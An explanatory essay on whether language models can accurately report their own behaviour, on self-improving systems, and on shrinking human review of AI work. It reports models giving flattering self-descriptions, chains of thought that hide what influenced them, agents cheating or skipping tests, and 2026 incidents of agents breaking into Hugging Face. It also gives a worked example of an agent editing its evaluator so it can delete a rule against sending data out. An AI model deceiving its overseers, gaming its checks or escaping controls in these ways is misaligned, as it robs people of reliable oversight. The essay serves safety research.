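Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, leaves the argument about introspection unresolved and trains models to report internal facts that anyone with access to the network can check. For example, some models send each word to a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. A model can't tell from its text which experts were used, and a random guess at the top expert in a layer of one of Geiping's models would be right once in 256 times. Models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities. Since a supervisor with access to the network can look up the answers directly, the questions are mainly useful for measuring how reliable a model's reports are. The results do not show whether the same model would report a fault that nobody can look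 up.

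## What models say about their own behaviour and reasoning

A supervisor is more likely to ask an agent how it tends to behave, why it chose one edit over another, or whether it cut corners than which of its subnetworks was active. Researchers can test many of these answers by comparing them with the model's behaviour. The evidence is strongest for narrow questions about a single answer or kind of choice, and much weaker for questions about a model's general tendencies.

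### Predicting a single answer

If a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, it should predict itself better than another model can, even when the other model has studied its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving models a prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence to complete. In a separate conversation, they asked what the second character of the model's answer to that prompt would be. They didn't ask for the whole answer because the model could have produced it by completing the sentence. The models had to reply without a chain of thought.

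At first, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o's. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

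Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without training it on any new predictions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model makes these predictions by simulating itself. For example, if asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". A simulation runs on the model's current weights, which would explain why the predictions partly kept up with the change.

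It would also explain why the models failed on long answers. They could not beat simple guessing when asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues concede that the tasks the models succeeded at have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know the answer can run the prompt.

Another of their tests is closer to what a supervisor needs. Models had to predict whether a model would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time. Both did much better than the 50% baseline, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

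Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether a model is introspecting at all when it predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly simply because the two behave differently. Comparing nearly identical models is fairer, so the researchers tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

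In one study, researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated which sentence each model was more likely to produce. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. They did not, and a test on predicting words gave the same result. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, with no extra advantage when they were the same model.

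This does not refute the earlier result, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models had no special insight into the temperature (randomness) setting used to generate their text, but it accepts that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger, trained models. Training a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's answers would be a more decisive test. Even a clear advantage for Llama in predicting its own answers would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who point out that a model can simulate its next answer without representing anything about its own internal states.

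### Reporting what drove a choice

A supervisor usually wants to know why an agent made a choice, but seldom has the true reason to compare with the agent's explanation. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by creating the reasons themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. Each option's score is the weighted sum of its attribute values.

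In an invented example, Macbeth gives quiet a weight of +80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and chooses between two condos that are otherwise equal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first condo has 0.9 for quiet and 0.5 for ceiling height, so it scores 72 − 20 = 52. The second has 0.4 and 0.1, so it scores 32 − 4 = 28, and Macbeth chooses the first. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 such choices and never showed them the weights.

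The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked the model in separate conversations to state its weights. The stated and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the estimated weights. The same models without this training gave answers almost unrelated to the weights, so common sense about condos does not explain the result.

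The reports improved after Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters. The correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, enough to account for more than half of the variation. The best result the researchers cite for people on this kind of task is about 0.80. The correlations also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, for characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. That improvement is harder to interpret, because the models were relying on common-sense ideas of what such characters would want, and another model might have guessed those too.

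Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models a description of Macbeth's preferences, which they later repeated. Such a description can be accurate when a supervisor asks for it, but if later training changes the model's choices without changing the description, the model will keep reporting its old preferences.

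### Checking whether a report and a choice share a cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats this experiment with open models and examines the computation behind the reports. When Qwen3-32B was trained to make choices, its reports improved much later than its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000 these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model on its reports.

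In a self-improvement loop, this delay could produce a competent model whose explanations are mostly wrong. An evaluator that scored only the choices would measure a modest gain between the two versions, so a loop designed to save computing power might well stop at the earlier one. The delay is not universal, since Gemma-4-31B learned to report accurately without it.

The later version of Qwen stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. In a smaller Qwen model that normally described its preferences inaccurately, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use.

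The researchers then looked for a way to tell, without reading the reports, which models reported their preferences accurately. They built 32 pairs of models by adding a small set of trainable weights to the early and late versions of Qwen. Both models in a pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting.

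The study compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. If three parts contribute 8, 1 and 0 to choosing and 7, 2 and 0 to reporting, the similarity is about 0.99. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 8 to reporting, the similarity is about 0.02. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08, which suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices.

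The groups overlap too much for a supervisor to judge a single model this way. The scores had standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If they followed bell curves, a pass mark of 0.2 would reject about 30% of the accurate reporters and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. Some of the rejected models might be giving correct reports that don't depend on the preferences they describe. The test also needs a task that reveals the behaviour, and the researchers have tried it only on simple preferences they created.

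### Describing general tendencies

Most safety questions are about tendencies, such as how often an agent misuses a tool or lies under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' descriptions of their tendencies with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. They tested six small to mid-sized models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without reasoning.

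Each evaluation covers many situations. In one evaluation, a user challenges the model's correct answers in different school and university subjects, and the researchers record how often the model gives in for each subject. They then ask the model to predict these rates. A useful prediction should at least give higher numbers for the subjects where the model gives in more often, even if it doesn't get every rate right. The main score is therefore the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

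| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
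| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour a good deal, but asking the model about itself did not. Models also had no advantage in using records of their own behaviour. A model given records of its past behaviour in other situations scored 0.19 when predicting its own behaviour, while a different model given the same records scored 0.28.

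Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's claim that it would not do something is therefore poor reassurance, and a supervisor who has to ask would do better to ask what a capable AI agent would do.

On some evaluations of agents, as much as 97% of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to a model, so models had individual behaviour to report. Only about 4% was specific to a model on the evaluation of which subjects models find hard, which left them almost nothing individual to report there. Models saw only the opening of the longer agent tasks, so they may have failed to describe their own behaviour on them because long interactions are hard to predict. The frontier models' descriptions were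 not detectably better than the smaller models', although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

The results suggest that models may have some self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, predictions based on the exact questions still added a little information, though some of this may come from reading the questions well.

A generic answer is especially unhelpful to someone supervising a self-improvement loop. If retraining gave an agent an unusual habit of deleting tests it can't pass, a description of AI agents in general wouldn't reveal the habit, because the description would be the same before and after retraining.

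### The fixed-point problem

Training a model to describe its own behaviour correctly can change that behaviour, because the same weights produce both the description and the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this the fixed-point problem. They found it when they tried to correct the self-descriptions of four models by measuring each model's behaviour and training the model to describe it.

1. Measure. An agent skips slow tests in 30% of its tasks.
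2. Train. The developer trains the agent to say "30%" when someone asks how often it skips tests.
3. Shift. The training also changes how the agent works, and it now skips tests in 20% of its tasks.
4. Ask. The agent says "30%", which accurately describes the model it used to be.
5. Repeat. The developer starts again from the original model and trains it to say "20%". This time the trained agent skips tests in about 17% of its tasks.

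The developer needs a number that stays true after the agent has learned to say it. Let *f*(*r*) be the agent's rate of skipping tests after training to report the rate *r*. The report is accurate only if

*f*(*r*) = *r*

A value of *r* that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. If *f*(*r*) = 10 + *r*/3, the fixed point is 15%. The error shrinks from 10 points to 3.3 and then 1.1, so a few rounds are enough to make the description close to accurate. If the behaviour reacts more strongly to the training, the error can grow with each round and the description may never match it.

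Training shifted Llama-3.3-70B's measured behaviour by 0.269, more than five times as much as Gemma-4-31B's. After one round, Gemma's description of its own behaviour was nearly accurate, while Llama's partly described how it had behaved before training. A developer who tested Llama's answers against the original measurements would have missed this and overestimated how accurately it described its current behaviour.

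Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its tendencies and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that a model can compute its next answer internally and then describe it, but its average behaviour over thousands of situations isn't present in any one computation, so training can only make the model memorise the average.

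A self-improvement loop makes a memorised average go out of date even faster. Suppose the developer has reached the fixed point, and the agent correctly says that it skips tests in 15% of its tasks. The next update rewards it for finishing sooner, and it begins to skip tests in 40% of them. Nothing in that update corrects the agent's description, so it may keep saying "15%". The loop has changed *f*, and the developer has to search for a new fixed point.

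Measuring the agent's behaviour after every update would keep its self-description accurate, but a supervisor who has those measurements has little need to ask the agent. The self-description would save work only if training the agent on measured behaviour also made it describe unmeasured behaviour accurately. Blandfort and Pawar found no broad transfer of this kind.

### The chain of thought as a self-report

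Many models produce a self-report without being asked, as a chain of thought. The text may leave out something that affected the answer, so it is not always a reliable record of the real reasons.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting hints in the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but reliably answers C when the prompt includes a note suggesting C. The hint has changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If the chain of thought instead contains only an argument for C based on the subject matter, the supervisor is reading a plausible explanation that omits the real cause.

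Yanda Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The reasoning models they tested often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised this rate at first, but it levelled off well short of full disclosure.

These tests measure what a model volunteers. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model might be able to report an influence if asked directly. They add that even when a chain of thought mentions the real cause, the model might be making a sensible guess, as an outsider would. A supervisor can tolerate guesses as long as they are right, but guesses become less reliable as models begin to act for reasons that people would not think of.

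An incomplete chain of thought can still be monitorable, meaning that a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but a plan with many steps is harder to carry out without written notes. How much a model can do without them has to be tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated 3² − 2 silently, but that is much simpler than planning an attack on an evaluator.

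Developers can also make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Researchers widely consider it unsafe to train a model directly on what its chain of thought says, because this could teach the model to hide its intentions. A system that revises its own training methods might introduce such training pressure without any person deciding that it should.

### Training models to confess

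OpenAI has tried having models admit misbehaviour in a separate confession, written after the main answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that the confession earns reward only for honesty, while the main answer is still judged on correctness, style and safety. If the model cheated on a test and admits it, the admission raises the reward for the confession and does not lower the reward for the answer.

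In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare model confessions to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. They hypothesise that models will confess honestly under this arrangement because lying no longer protects anything.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers added confession training to GPT-5's ordinary reinforcement learning 25% of the time. Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* reports that GPT-5 Thinking had an average confession rate of 74.3%, a rate of at least 50% in 11 of 12 test suites, and a false-negative rate of 4.4%.

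The 74.3% confession rate and the 4.4% false-negative rate are consistent if the first counts only the runs where the model misbehaved and the second counts all runs. In 1,000 runs, for example, the model might misbehave in 171, confess in 127 of these and stay silent in 44. The supervisor would then learn of about three quarters of the misbehaviour, which is useful but less than the 4.4% figure suggests. Neither figure shows how often the model confesses to something it didn't do.

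A model can confess to a violation more easily than it can describe its tendencies, because it has just done the task and can reread what it wrote. But another model with the same transcript might detect the violation equally well. *Strangers to Themselves* similarly found that an outside model made better use of a model's records than that model did. Confessions would be most valuable where the transcript doesn't reveal the problem, for example if a model deliberately did worse than it could. They would not help if the model had not detected the problem.

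Confessions also do not stop misbehaviour. Particle.news reports that the researchers see them as a diagnostic tool rather than a safeguard, so somebody has to act on what the model admits. In a self-improvement loop, the obvious response, discarding any candidate model that confesses, could undermine the method. If two candidates cheat equally often, but one admits it 80% of the time and the other 40% of the time, the loop will tend to keep the one that confesses less, even if every training run rewarded honesty.

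## Whether self-improvement requires introspection

Models can detect some changes to their internal states but describe their own general tendencies poorly. If self-improvement required good self-knowledge, this weakness would limit how far a system could improve without people. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue for roughly this requirement in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, proposing that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can obtain a description of itself, simulate what it describes, and modify it.

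They call this capacity introspection, but it differs from what the injection experiments tested. A program could have it by running a copy of its own code, even if it never reported anything. Correctly reporting an injected thought would not be enough for a model to qualify, because noticing one thought falls far short of having a usable description of the whole system.

### Machines that build machines

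The argument starts from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are and, over many generations, more complex. Von Neumann suggested that machines can build only simpler machines until they reach a critical level of complexity, above which they can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex.

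He linked this threshold to self-reproduction and worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. One such machine would be a robot in a warehouse full of loose parts. It has a builder that assembles whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. It also carries a blueprint of these three components. The controller directs the copier to make two copies of the blueprint and the builder to make a new robot from one of them, then attaches the other copy to the new robot.

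The robot uses the same blueprint both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy, so the blueprint does not have to contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain a smaller picture, and so on forever. If the robot also has a lamp, and a random change to the blueprint makes the lamp brighter, its descendants inherit the brighter lamp. If the change breaks the copier instead, its descendants cannot reproduce.

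### Programs that contain their own description

The same trick works in text. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself:

Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The words inside the quotation marks act as the blueprint, and the words outside act as the machine. A program that prints its own source code, called a quine, has the same two parts. One line of the programming language Python is enough:

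`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes this. It guarantees that for any procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. For example, if *f* turns a program into one that prints the original's source, then *e* prints its own source. The same works for printing the program's length. A programmer can therefore write code that uses its own full source without getting it from outside.

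Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a self-improving program. The program obtains its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a revised version. For example, a sorting program might simulate itself on a test list, detect that it compares some items twice, and write a successor that doesn't. The successor then does the same with its own source code. Without the step limit, a program that simulates itself simulating itself might never finish.

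### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a much stricter self-improver. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms state formally how the hardware works, what the initial software is, what is known about the surroundings, and how to calculate utility, the measure of success. The machine looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

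utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search

The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that doing so has higher utility than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the option of making any rewrite it might find later, so the machine has also proved that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. It doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of either option. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher will save more time than the change takes. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace its measure of success, if it can prove that the new measure is better according to the old one.

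The machine can't make some beneficial rewrites, because their benefit can't be proved from its axioms. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because people couldn't prove that those rewrites help either. Producing a proof in practice is a more serious problem. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) calls the required proof "extremely hard indeed", because it must also cover all later rewrites. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to AI systems. Even an apparently useful change, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, may not help, because its effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one agent can confuse another.

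Proving that a change improves a large neural network would require a formal definition of a good answer and a formal description of the people who will ask the questions. Nobody has such definitions for most of what people want from a language model. The proof would also have to show how changing billions of weights affects the network's answers across all the inputs that matter, and training doesn't produce written rules that could shorten it.

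### What the theorems establish

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that their self-improving program can turn into any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. Any part can change, including the part that makes the modifications. But the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement. Its proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order. They also prove that no evaluator can decide, for every possible program, whether that program meets a given performance standard, so the self-improving program can't always determine in advance whether a change will help.

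Another of their theorems is more directly relevant to the threshold. According to the theorem, a finite system must contain a description of itself and the machinery to read it if the system can write anything anywhere in itself, works out every edit itself, and receives none of its own source from outside. They argue that changing one part while preserving the rest means producing the whole new program, which requires access to every part.

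This reasoning suits the formal model better than ordinary software. Programs in the model write out a complete successor at every step, whereas a text editor can change line 40 of a file and leave the other lines unchanged on the disk. One could reply that the disk then supplies part of the program from outside. If so, the result depends heavily on where one draws the system's boundary.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang only conjecture that self-improving AI has a threshold. The theorem concerns a system that can modify every part of itself, and a loop might improve for a long time without that ability. They have no measure of complexity that would show whether a language model is above or below the threshold, and they leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual.

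They state that Kleene's theorem alone does not show that current models fall below the threshold. They base their judgement that current models do on experiments and on how the models are built. There is no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit into the text a model can process at once.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also point out that many self-improvement loops stall, but this is weak evidence that a lack of self-knowledge is the cause. A model revising its answers unaided can fail because it has no outside check on them. The researchers themselves note that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

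### Improvement without self-knowledge

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without examining their own genes. Random mutations produce variants, and the antibiotic kills most of those that lack resistance.

Software can improve in the same way. Suppose one random edit in 200 makes a program 1% faster, and a reliable test rejects all the others. A thousand attempts will yield about five useful edits, which together make the program about 5% faster. If knowledge of the program raised the success rate to one edit in 20, about 100 attempts would be enough. Self-knowledge reduces the number of attempts needed, but the search works without it. The loop still needs the test, because otherwise it would keep the useless and harmful edits too.

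Zhang, Yuan and Zhang exclude blind change from their theorem by requiring the system to compute its own edits. They place it below the threshold, where von Neumann expected machines to degenerate. But by their own account of his theory, random changes can produce more sophisticated machines once those machines can reproduce. Bacteria can reproduce, so they are above von Neumann's threshold, but copying a description doesn't require simulating or understanding it. AI systems need even less to reproduce, because an ordinary computer can copy their files.

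The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between blind search and deliberate self-redesign. Its agents choose their edits by examining their own code and failures, without access to the language model's activations or weights. After 80 rounds, the share of software problems solved on a standard benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Gains tapered off quickly in a comparison where the original agent made all the edits, so improving the agents that did the editing helped.

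The researchers then tested both the original and the evolved harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search had never used. The original solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The improvement therefore cannot have depended on knowledge of that model's internal states. However, the result covers only one kind of task, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't know whether longer runs would keep producing gains.

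### A self-description in the files

A laboratory already has most of what a self-improver must obtain according to the argument: the code that defines a model, the training scripts, much of the data, the logs and the weights. An agent with access to these files can read them, change them and run a copy of the model to see what happens.

The agent can improve its successor without detecting anything about its own activations. Suppose it is trying to stop its successor from forgetting instructions during long tasks, and most failures in the logs come after about 50,000 words. The agent adds longer examples to the training data, trains a small model on them, and measures whether that model forgets less. If the result is good, the agent repeats the change at full scale.

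This method has limits. The weights file is a complete record of the model, but it doesn't show which weights cause the forgetting, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. A model that could accurately report the cause might save many failed experiments. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang similarly see self-descriptions kept outside the model, such as a running list of its abilities and failures, as a possible way towards the threshold. They warn, however, that these descriptions are approximate and that a system relying on them could overlook whatever they leave out.

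They also hold that a system given its own code by its surroundings is not improving autonomously. That definition is reasonable for a theorem, but we can infer little from it about what a laboratory could automate. They accept that the system being improved can be an agent made up of a model and its harness. If we count the laboratory's whole automated setup as the system, including its file storage, the description is inside the system. *Hyperagents* (2026) takes a step in this direction by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it into a single editable program, so the method of improvement can change too.

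Poor introspection may therefore make a self-improvement loop slower or more expensive without stopping the model from becoming more capable. It is a bigger problem for supervisors, because a test can show that a new version performs better without revealing why, or how it would behave in untested situations. If the model can't report these things accurately, supervisors can't rely on its answers, however capable it becomes.

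Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that if the threshold can't be crossed, systems will remain dependent on outside feedback, which would preserve human oversight. But depending on outside feedback doesn't guarantee human oversight, because the feedback can come from an automatic benchmark, as it does for the Darwin Gödel Machine, without a person having to approve the system's changes.

### Rules that a program can rewrite

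Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proved that a program can rewrite every part of itself, so if a safety rule is part of the program, some series of modifications removes it. Adding a check to protect the rule doesn't solve the problem if the check is also part of the program.

For example, suppose an agent's code contains a rule against sending data outside the company, and its evaluator rejects any edit that deletes the rule. The agent first edits the evaluator so that it no longer checks for the rule. This edit passes because the rule is still there. The agent then deletes the rule, and the evaluator accepts the change. The rule is binding only if it is enforced by something the agent cannot modify, such as a separate machine that blocks the connection.

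The result shows only that a way to remove the rule exists. A rule inside the program may hold for years if the agent has no reason to change it. The result also assumes that the agent can modify its entire source, so a rule in a file it can't write to counts as outside the program. But in a loop that retrains its own model, trained habits such as refusing dangerous requests are inside, because the next round of training can remove them.

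Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe human and institutional oversight as currently the only natural boundary of this kind. Their proof doesn't require the boundary to be human or institutional, since locked hardware or a separate computer would also meet its conditions. But a technical boundary works only if the agent can't get through it, and agents had already compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure by July 2026. Someone also has to decide what the boundary enforces and who may change it.

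Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change some of its controls, including its selection rules, its time limits and the isolated environments in which the agents run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest also exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows how a fixed check can provide a guarantee even when the program it governs keeps changing. In Lu's model, a learner works out an unknown rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. The program that chooses the questions may rewrite itself, but it can't alter the check that determines which questions are accepted and when the learner no longer needs the teacher.

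In one of Lu's examples, the rule selects some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers yes if their sum is odd. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the answers are no, yes and yes. The third answer follows from the other two, so the rule could still use either the last two digits or only the first of the three. The check therefore rejects the question about 6, and the learner asks about 1 instead. That answer settles the rule for every number, so the learner can safely stop consulting the teacher.

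The guarantee holds no matter how the question-choosing program rewrites itself, but it depends on knowing in advance that only three digits matter. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary programs. A person can prove it directly in simple cases, but nobody has a comparable specification for what a language model should do.

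## What is gained and risked when people review less

Lu's fixed check works because people could specify in advance what the learner had to get right. Most changes to an AI system can't be checked this way, so a person has to judge each one before the loop can continue.

### Why review becomes the slow step

Amdahl's law shows how much that wait costs. Let *h* be the share of the work that stays with people at their old speed, and let *s* be how many times faster the rest becomes. The whole process then speeds up by

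S = 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If people keep 10% of the work and machines do the rest 20 times faster, the overall speedup S is 1/(0.1 + 0.045), or about 6.9. Even if the machines took no time, the whole process would run only 10 times faster.

The pressure to remove people grows as the machines improve. If machines do their part of the work only twice as fast, cutting the human share from 10% to 5% raises the overall speedup from 1.8 to 1.9, which is hardly worth any risk. If they do it 20 times faster, the 10% left to people takes up 69% of the total time, and the same cut raises the speedup from 6.9 to 10.3. Doubling the machines' speed instead would raise it only to 8.2, so a manager who wants a faster loop will look at the reviewers first.

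Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. It expects engineers to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs. They would then only review code, and if they couldn't keep up, their reading speed would limit the pace of AI development.

Reviewing less can save a lot of time. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Spending a full day reviewing each fix would have taken more than three working years, cancelling most of the saving.

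### How much people can still read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how little of AI agents' output people could read. Ten thousand agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers who did nothing but read could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one word in 10,000. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the share they could read would fall to about one word in a million after four years.

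The assumed writing speed is a chipmaker's figure for one model, and agents also spend time waiting for results. However, Anthropic's main internal platform was already running about 30,000 agents at once in August 2026. A better objection is that nobody needs to read everything, because much of what an agent writes records dead ends, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't need to read every notebook. But somebody has to choose what people read, and if an AI model writes the summaries, the supervisor relies on that model to include whatever matters.

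People may also stop reading carefully. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation showing that people check a machine's work less once it has been right a few times. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. The company takes this as evidence that the code is improving, which is plausible, but staff who were paying less attention would also make fewer corrections. One employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic could tell the two explanations apart by planting errors in Claude's work and counting how many its staff catch.

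### How a fault passes to the next generation

A fault that gets past review can end up in every later version. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Some inherited faults are visible. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, a self-modifying agent passed on an instruction to skip a security check, and a person could have found that instruction by reading the agent's prompts.

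Others are much harder to find. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although its new training data never mentioned animals. Models also picked up harmful tendencies this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

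The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that any model could learn. When two models start from the same weights, training one to copy the other's numbers also moves its weights towards the other's more generally. The researchers proved a version of this for a single small training step.

A developer who trains each generation from scratch, with new starting weights, should therefore be fairly safe from this effect. A loop that keeps retraining one model on its own output is more exposed. It is less clear how well the result applies to faults that arise naturally, because the researchers created the traits they were looking for.

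A simple calculation shows how faults could accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of developing a new fault, and the checks miss 20% of faults. The chance of a new undetected fault is then 2% per generation. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the company reviews less and the checks miss 40% of faults instead, the chance rises to about 56%. A faster loop also completes 20 generations sooner.

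The calculation assumes that faults and misses are independent from one generation to the next. If repeated checks on the same fault were also independent, each later round would have an 80% chance of catching an inherited fault, and the fault would survive five more rounds only about once in 3,000 times. But if the checks miss 20% of faults because they cannot detect one fifth of all kinds of fault, any fault they miss once will get past them every time.

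Shared blind spots also make a second reviewer less useful. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, together they miss only 4%, which lowers the 20-generation risk from 33% to about 8%. If the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first, the risk stays at 33%.

Shared blind spots can lower the chance of at least one undetected fault while leaving the company worse off if one does occur. Suppose every generation in a line of models tends to develop the same kind of fault, and there is a 20% chance that the checks can't detect that kind. The chance of at least one undetected fault falls to about 18%, but a line with the undetectable kind will accumulate two such faults on average.

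People can be useful reviewers even when they are less accurate than a model, if they miss different things. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught bugs that its engineers had missed, and the engineers may catch faults that a reviewer from the same model family would miss. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a second copy of the model may let those faults through.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents, and when

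In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

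The victim had gone public three days before the developer noticed anything, and ten days had passed since the first recorded action. Reviewing the actions afterwards at one a minute would take more than seven working weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause in training its latest models became public on August 18, when ABC News reported it in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

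That summer, OpenAI agents also went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI disclosed this only on September 25, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that report. The incidents do not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information.

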